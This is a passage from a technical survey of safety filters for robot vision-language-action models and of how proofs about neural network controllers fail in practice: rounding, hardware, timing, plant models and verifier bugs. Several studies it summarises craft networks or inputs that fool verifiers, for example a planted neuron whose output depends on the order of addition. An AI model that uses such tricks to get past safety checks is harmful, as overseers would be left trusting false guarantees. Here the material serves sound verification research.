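| Filter | Part protected | Obstacles | Collisions, without and with filter | Task completed, without and with filter | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, Hu and colleagues | Hand | Stationary | 83%, 31% | 58%, 68% | 0.4 ms, program only |
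| KNOWS, Park and colleagues | Hand | Moving | 76%, 27% | 69%, 69% | 49 ms, with tracking |
| Five ellipsoids, Agarwal and Raghunathan | Gripper, wrist, forearm | Moving and stationary | 66%, 27% | 63%, 61% | 2.2 ms, program only |
| VLPSA, Wilkinson and colleagues | Whole arm and held object | Stationary | 77%, 9% | 49%, 56% | 8.5 ms, with barrier computation |

VLPSA also ran on a physical arm with two lidars and two stereo cameras. In one continuous trial, a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace while the robot moved a banana to a bowl twice, and the barrier function stayed positive throughout. The guarantee assumes that the map includes every part of every obstacle and that the motors follow the commanded speeds. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions in simulation to obstacles the cameras did not capture, objects that slipped in the gripper, and simulated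 contacts that stopped the arm from following its commands.

### Barrier conditions during generation

All four filters correct actions after the model has produced them. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applies the correction while the model is still generating. After each of the ten flow-matching steps, the program adds up the velocities in the unfinished chunk to predict where the hand will be at each of the next ten moments. If the predicted path violates the barrier condition anywhere, it finds the smallest change to the whole chunk that makes the path satisfy the condition. The model then continues from the corrected chunk.

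Unlike filtering single actions, this lets the robot start to steer around an obstacle several actions before it gets there, and the remaining flow-matching steps can adapt the rest of the motion to the detour. The program makes its last correction after the last flow-matching step, so the model cannot undo it.

In SafeLIBERO runs where the robot could move its hand but not turn it, this method avoided collisions in 82.8 percent of cases and completed 81.6 percent of tasks, compared with 77.9 and 68.1 percent for AEGIS. The gap in completion was widest on long tasks with several stages, where this method completed 76.8 percent and AEGIS completed 43.8 percent.

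The comparison is not quite even, because English and colleagues took the obstacle positions from the simulator, while their figures for AEGIS match those that Hu and colleagues obtained with cameras. Even with exact obstacle positions, 17 percent of the runs with English and colleagues' program ended in a collision. The program treats obstacles as spheres, uses an approximate formula for distance and does not account for the arm behind the hand. AEGIS did better on one task, where the arm had to bend into an unusual position.

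*SafeFlowMatcher* (2025) also combines flow matching with barrier functions, but it predicts a complete path before correcting it in a separate phase. Its tests cover mazes, simulated walking robots and block stacking. They measure both safety and how often the planner gets trapped, because a path that stops in front of an obstacle satisfies the barrier condition without reaching the goal.

### Safe but lost

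A filter can keep a robot safe but still make it fail at its task, because the filter's corrections lead to situations that were rare or absent in the model's training data. Hu and colleagues noticed this with AEGIS, where avoiding an obstacle can leave the robot's hand at a height rarely seen in training, and the model may then behave erratically.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured the effect on a physical robot arm. The tasks were to put a sponge into a basket and to close a drawer, and an obstacle blocked the direct path in every test run. Each model learned from 200 demonstrations per task. In one version, all 200 followed the direct path. In the other two, 150 took different routes, with no obstacle in the way in one version and around an obstacle in the other. Each figure below is the share of 20 runs that were both safe and successful.

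| Training and filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T N1.5, sponge | GR00T N1.5, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct path, with filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied routes without obstacles, with filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Varied routes around obstacles, with filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

Every run without the filter ended in a collision, while none of the 240 runs with it did. But with the filter, π0.5 rarely completed its tasks unless it had been trained on demonstrations of varied routes. The number of demonstrations was held constant, so the gain came from their variety. Routes recorded without any obstacle helped nearly as much as routes around one, which is useful because engineers rarely know in advance what will be in the way.

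Huang and colleagues give a short argument for why this works. Let p₀ be the distribution of states in the direct demonstrations, p₁ the distribution in the varied ones, and q the distribution the robot meets with the filter running. If a fraction β of the demonstrations are varied, the triangle inequality gives

distance(mixture, q) ≤ (1 − β) · distance(p₀, q) + β · distance(p₁, q).

If the varied demonstrations are closer to q than the direct ones are, adding any share of them brings the training data closer to what the robot will meet. Engineers cannot tell from this argument which routes satisfy that condition, because nobody knows q before the robot runs.

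Varied training did not make the safety filter unnecessary. When Huang and colleagues turned the filter off for the sponge task, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80 percent of runs after training on varied routes without obstacles, and in 65 percent after training on routes around obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50 and 35 percent, respectively.

### Filters inside the network

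Engineers can also prevent the mismatch by training the network with the filter in place. BarrierNet, which Wei Xiao and colleagues published in 2023, makes the quadratic program the last layer of the network. The training signal passes through it as it does through OptNet, the solver layer from the section on built-in constraints. The network also learns how strict the barrier condition should be in each situation. In the small plant, this would mean choosing γ as well as proposing an action. Training can set γ anywhere between 0 and 1 without weakening the safety guarantee, because the action −0.5x leaves h unchanged and so always satisfies the condition.

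The same group built a version for end-to-end driving from camera images and tested lane following and obstacle avoidance on a real car. Its barrier condition involves the car's position in its lane and its distance from obstacles. Camera images don't give these quantities directly, so some part of the system has to estimate them, as in AEGIS.

A filter gives the same guarantee whether engineers train the network with it or add it later, because the last operation is the same quadratic program either way. In the drone experiments described in the section on built-in constraints, however, networks trained with the filter mostly performed better. Training a model with billions of parameters this way takes a lot of computation, and engineers would have to repeat it for each new type of constraint. A filter added afterwards works with the model as it is, and varied demonstrations recover much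 of the lost performance.

### Rule-based layers in cars

Driving companies face the same problem with their learned planners. NVIDIA (2025), which sells computers and software to carmakers, outlines a design for its Halos safety system in which an end-to-end driving model and a conventional modular system run side by side. "Safety guardrails" check for anomalies and signs of uncertainty. The car follows the end-to-end plan if it passes these checks, and a fallback plan if it doesn't.

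GamesBeat's *Nvidia Drive Hyperion* also describes a safety system running in parallel with the learned system. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* identifies Alpamayo as the current driving model and describes "independent safety checks" alongside it. In a post about its Halos operating system, NVIDIA calls the guardrails deterministic and rule-based, with behaviour that stays within defined bounds.

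These descriptions come from NVIDIA, which sells the product, and do not show how often the checks catch a bad plan. Halos also has outside certificates. For example, the testing company TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's development process and an operating system for cars. Such certificates concern how engineers built the software and do not establish that every plan the car follows is safe.

Choosing between two plans is simpler than solving a quadratic program. For the small plant, the rule would use the network's action if it keeps 1.5x + u between −2 and 2, and −0.5x otherwise. This is safe from every state in the range because −0.5x is always available and holds the state where it is. A car has no fallback that is safe in every situation, since braking hard is safe on an empty road but may cause a crash in dense traffic.

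The check and the fallback also depend on what the car's sensors detect. If both the learned model and the modular system miss a pedestrian in the dark, the plan passes the check. Waymo's trajectory checks did not keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes.

### What the proof depends on

With a filter, the proof of safety depends on perception, the plant model and the list of hazards, not on the learned model's weights. An error in any of the three can make the filter fail for the small plant.

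A safety filter, like a projection layer, can fail if the sensor reading is wrong. If the sensor reads 1.8 when the true state is 1.9, the filter permits an action of −0.7, and the next state is 1.5 × 1.9 − 0.7 = 2.15, which exceeds the bound of 2. Allowing for sensor errors of up to 0.1 lowers the highest permitted action to −0.85, which keeps the next state at or below 2.

The wider margin can leave the quadratic program without a solution. At a reading of 2, the filter has to allow for a state of 2.1, which would need an action of −1.15, but the strongest action available is −1. If the plant started inside the safe range, its true state is at most 2, so an action of −1 still keeps it safe. Agarwal and Raghunathan's rule would let the original action through, and a proposal of −0.2 at a true state of 2 would take the plant to 2.8, outside the safe range. Stopping, as KNOWS does, means an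 action of zero, which takes the plant from 2 to 3. A robot arm usually stays put when it stops, but an unstable machine such as a drone needs a different fallback.

An error in the plant model has a similar effect. If the state grows by a factor of 1.6 per step instead of 1.5, an input of −0.7 takes a correctly measured state of 1.8 to 2.18 instead of 2.0. The guarantee for the arms likewise assumes that every joint moves as the filter predicts.

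The list of hazards is the hardest part to check. A filter for the small plant that enforces only the upper limit would allow u = −1 at x = −1, which would make the next state −2.5. In 6 of Agarwal and Raghunathan's 624 runs with one pattern of motion, the vision-language model gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name, and the filter applied its constraint to a different object. Even a filter with a perfect map prevents only the kinds of harm that its engineers wrote into the barrier function, so a robot carrying a full cup of coffee can avoid every obstacle and still tip the cup.

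## Does a proof about the network hold for the machine that runs it?

Even a correct proof applies to a mathematical model in which the network computes with exact numbers, each action takes effect on time and the plant follows its equations. A deployed controller rounds its numbers, runs on particular hardware and moves a physical machine, and any of these differences can invalidate the guarantee.

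### Rounding

Computers store most network values as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million), so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of the 1 it gives in 64-bit arithmetic.

Tiny errors matter most where a guarantee has no margin. At x = 2, the small plant needs an action of exactly −1. The next 32-bit number above −1 is only about 0.00000006 larger, but if the network outputs it, the state leaves the safe range permanently. The same happens when a projection layer stops just short of −1. A margin of one millionth would prevent this.

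An attacker can search for such cases, as Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They used MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, and two small image classifiers. Their search had three steps:

1. Darken an image until the verifier can only just prove that small pixel changes leave the answer the same.
2. Find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a different answer.
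3. Add random changes of up to 0.0000002 to the pixel values until rounding tips the answer.

They ran each classifier with five implementations of the same operation, all from the software library PyTorch. In 82 of 320 cases, they found an image that the verifier had ruled out. The fastest implementation, which also has the largest rounding errors, failed in 32 of its 64 cases.

The looser verifier CROWN could not prove anything about the darkened digit images, so it produced no false proofs about them. But Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN's proof was wrong.

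In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether a Lipschitz bound is loose enough to cover rounding errors. The test used a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and that its developers had formally verified. For three image classifiers trained in the usual way, Murray found false certificates only for image changes of at most about 0.000002 in size, which are too small to matter in practice.

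Murray then altered the digit classifier by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the numbers become so large that rounding removes the small digits that carry the signal. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. After a similar change to a classifier of small photographs, at least 7.9 percent of the certificates were false.

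A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are. Murray's certifier keeps the exact network's Lipschitz constant and adds a separate bound on the rounding error. It takes milliseconds per image and rejects every certificate that the search had refuted. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the Python program that applies it is unverified.

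### The same weights on different hardware

A rounding bound has to cover the order in which the computer adds numbers, but engineers often do not know that order. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX, the standard file format for exchanging networks, does not record it. The software that runs the network may also merge layers or choose among several algorithms.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited the effect of addition order on rounding by planting a neuron in a digit classifier. The neuron adds 512 ones to a very large number and then subtracts that number. If the computer adds the ones together first, the result is 512. If it starts with the large number, rounding removes each 1 as it is added, and the result is 0. The network classifies digits normally in the first case and wrongly in the second.

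None of the eight verifiers tested detected this fault, or another that depends on whether the computer uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. With the second fault, the same weights gave 98.11 percent accuracy at one precision and 0.11 percent at the other. The verifiers did detect a simpler version of the summation trick. On a graphics processor running PyTorch, changing only the batch size from one image to ten raised that network's accuracy from 0.11 percent to 98.11 percent.

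These faults were deliberate, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as extreme. They matter most to an engineer who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are reliable for a deployed network if the bounds follow its exact order of operations, precision and rounding rules. This requires software that computes in the same order every time. Another option is to restrict the network to whole-number arithmetic, where the order of addition doesn't change a sum as long as the results stay within the number format's range. But most leading verifiers assume real numbers, so this needs different verification methods.

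### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers also contain bugs. Kaulen and colleagues counted the wrong answers in the main track of the 2025 verification competition under two rules. Under the strict rule, a counterexample had to violate the property with no numerical tolerance when the organisers ran it. Under the looser rule, it could miss by up to 0.000001.

| Tool | Wrong answers, strict rule | Wrong answers, looser rule |
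|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The organisers tried the looser rule because some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another. It gives higher counts because each additional counterexample they accept contradicts any tool that claimed to have proved the property. The counts also include cases where a tool reported a violation without a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN and nnenum had none under either rule.

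For 2026 the organisers changed the rule again. A counterexample that misses by up to 0.0001 in the output still earns points, but it no longer counts against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that some borderline cases have no answer that holds for every implementation.

The competition's organisers detect a false proof mainly when another tool finds a counterexample, so an error that every tool makes can go unnoticed. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with networks trained to have counterexamples that standard attacks miss. Every property in the competition's version is false, so any claimed proof points to a bug. The benchmark revealed bugs in three established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, the competition's usual winner.

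### Checking the proof

According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), proving a mature verifier correct would be close to infeasible because it is a large and complex program. The verifier can instead output its proof for a much smaller program to check.

A counterexample is easy to check by running it through the network. A proof that none exists takes the form of a tree, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes. Each branching point is a case split, and each end point needs evidence that its case is impossible. For the two-neuron policy, one case has the first neuron off and the second on, which requires

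−(1.5x + 1) ≥ 0 and 1.5x − 1 ≥ 0.

Adding the two inequalities gives −2 ≥ 0, a contradiction, so the evidence is the multipliers 1 and 1. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) stores such multipliers as fractions, so the checker can use exact arithmetic without relying on the solver that found them.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of the tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Cordeiro and colleagues report that an exact checker for proofs from the verifier Marabou runs more slowly than Marabou's built-in checker, which uses floating-point arithmetic. Even a checked proof applies only to the network in exact arithmetic, so the controller's rounding needs a separate bound.

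### Timing

A proof also assumes a schedule for the controller's actions. In one benchmark from the 2026 closed-loop competition, a network applies torque to a pendulum that starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians from upright. From 0.5 to 1 second after the start, the angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian. The network reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its torque constant between readings.

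CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the pendulum meets this requirement, but immrax, which models the network as reacting continuously, found a violation. Sasaki and colleagues report that from the largest starting angle and speed, the pendulum does not get below 1 radian in time. This is probably because a held torque keeps pushing at full strength while the pendulum moves, whereas a continuous controller eases off. Upgrading the processor to react faster could therefore invalidate the proof.

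Delay can do more damage. The two-neuron policy normally moves the small plant from 0.1 to zero in one step. Suppose each action instead depends on the state two steps earlier, and the last three readings were all 0.1. The state then swings back and forth by growing amounts, reaching −0.62 at the fifth step and 2.6 at the ninth. The network still gives the same output for each reading, so no check of the network alone would reveal the problem.

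### Errors in the plant model

Many benchmark plants are much simpler than real machines. In the competition's benchmarks, the airplane's mass, moments of inertia and gravity are all set to 1, and the pendulum has no friction. Proofs about these plants are useful for comparing tools but do not certify a real aircraft.

A proof can also cover fewer disturbances than the problem allows. The unicycle benchmark includes an error of up to 0.0001 in the car's acceleration. JuliaReach treated this error as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover an error that changes during the drive.

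*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a robot arm that grasps space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for the system, then tested it in simulation and on a physical testbed. Some requirements that seemed to hold in simulation ran into the limits of the hardware. Programs that monitored the requirements while the robot ran detected faults that the engineers had introduced on purpose.

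The usual protection is to prove safety for a range of possible plants. If the small plant's growth factor is at most a and the disturbance is at most w per step, the controller can keep the state within a distance r of zero, where

r = (1 − w)/(a − 1).

With a = 1.5 and no disturbance, r is 2. Allowing for a = 1.6 and w = 0.1 shrinks the range by a quarter, to r = 1.5. Allowing for a = 2 and w = 0.5 shrinks it further, to r = 0.5. A wide margin can therefore make the machine almost useless, but a narrow one may not cover the real plant.

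Engineers can recover some of the range by measuring conditions during operation. The workshop report describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes in currents its designers could not fully model. The designers used reachability analysis while the vehicle was operating, so the margin did not have to cover every possible current at once.

### Retraining

A proof about a trained network covers one set of weights. The work needed after an update depends on the kind of guarantee.

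| Guarantee | Work after retraining |
|---|---|
| Fixed output range, projection layer or safety filter | None, if the retrained network does not supply the layer's or filter's own inputs |
| Lipschitz bound built into the layers | None |
| Lipschitz bound from a training penalty | Recompute the layer norms |
| Computed output range or reachable sets | Repeat the whole computation |
| Lyapunov or barrier function | Repeat the check, and find a new function if it fails |
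| Proved rule for safe actions, plus a network check | Repeat only the network check |
| Error limit from conformal prediction | Collect new calibration runs |

Repeating a check on the ACAS Xu networks takes seconds, but the most complete proof for the image-based braking system took about six weeks. A company that retrained its network every month would replace each version before such a proof was finished.

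Comparing the old and new networks may take less computation. For the small plant, the earlier argument about copying an expert applies, with the old network as the expert. The retrained network is safe if a verifier shows that its actions respect the action limits and differ from the old network's by no more than the safety margin. The competition's specification language could refer to only one network at a time until version 2.0, which its developers released in 2026.

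Changes other than retraining can also invalidate a proof. Converting the weights to a smaller number format changes the function the network computes, and a new software library may add numbers in a different order.

### What regulators ask for

Aviation regulators accept formal proof as one kind of evidence but do not require it for learned components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. Applicants have to define the operating conditions and show that the data cover them and that the trained model is stable and robust. Formal methods can supply some of this evidence alongside tests. The paper covers only models whose weights stay fixed after approval, and it excludes reinforcement learning, which produced many of the controllers in this field. In November 2025, EASA opened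 a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have been developing a joint standard for aircraft products that contain machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in late 2025. The draft sets out a development process for models trained before deployment and does not make a mathematical proof about the network a general requirement for approval. For conventional aircraft software, the DO-333 supplement lets developers replace some tests with formal analysis if they can justify that the method is sound. The competition's wrong answers suggest that soundness would be hard to justify for neural network verifiers.

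Neither the European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles nor Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a formal proof about the driving network, although a manufacturer could include one in its safety evidence. The EU regulation requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, scenario tests and reports from vehicles in service. It gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, more than twice the estimated total hours Waymo's cars had driven by mid-2026. The British act sets the standard of a careful and competent human driver.

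### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues argue that tests are not enough for AI systems that could cause great harm. They propose that such a system should come with a world model that describes how its actions affect its surroundings, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. For the small plant, the world model is the equation for the next state, and the specification is that x stays between −2 and 2.

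Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to symbols and cannot show that they match the world. Dickson also argues that the most serious threats involve systems, such as living organisms, that nobody can model or measure in enough detail. The cases in this section support the first point, since even a proof about a frictionless pendulum needed the right assumption about timing.

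A proof can cover the real plant even if the world model is not exact. For example, a proof for every growth factor up to 1.6 covers a plant whose true factor is 1.53, even if nobody knows that number. This only reduces the problem, because measurements can support the limit of 1.6 but cannot prove that the plant will never exceed it.

Another reply is that a conditional guarantee still narrows the possible causes of a failure. If the small plant leaves its proved range, its growth factor was above 1.6, a disturbance was above 0.1, or the sensor, the motor or the computer did not behave as the proof assumed. Engineers can test each assumption separately, which is much easier than testing every situation the controller might face. They can also monitor the assumptions during operation.

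However, a monitor may detect a broken assumption too late. With a growth factor of 1.6 and a disturbance of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the small plant can move from 1.5 to 1.7 in one step, even with the strongest correction. The monitor would detect the unexpected jump, but with that growth factor no permitted action can bring the state back once it exceeds about 1.67.

The value of a conditional proof depends on how well engineers can check its assumptions. A drug-dosing controller relies on a few measurable quantities, such as how fast a patient's body clears the drug. A driving network also relies on assumptions about other road users, whose behaviour has no known equation. A proof about its braking distance can still rule out one cause of crashes, but engineers have to use road data to estimate the risk from unexpected behaviour.
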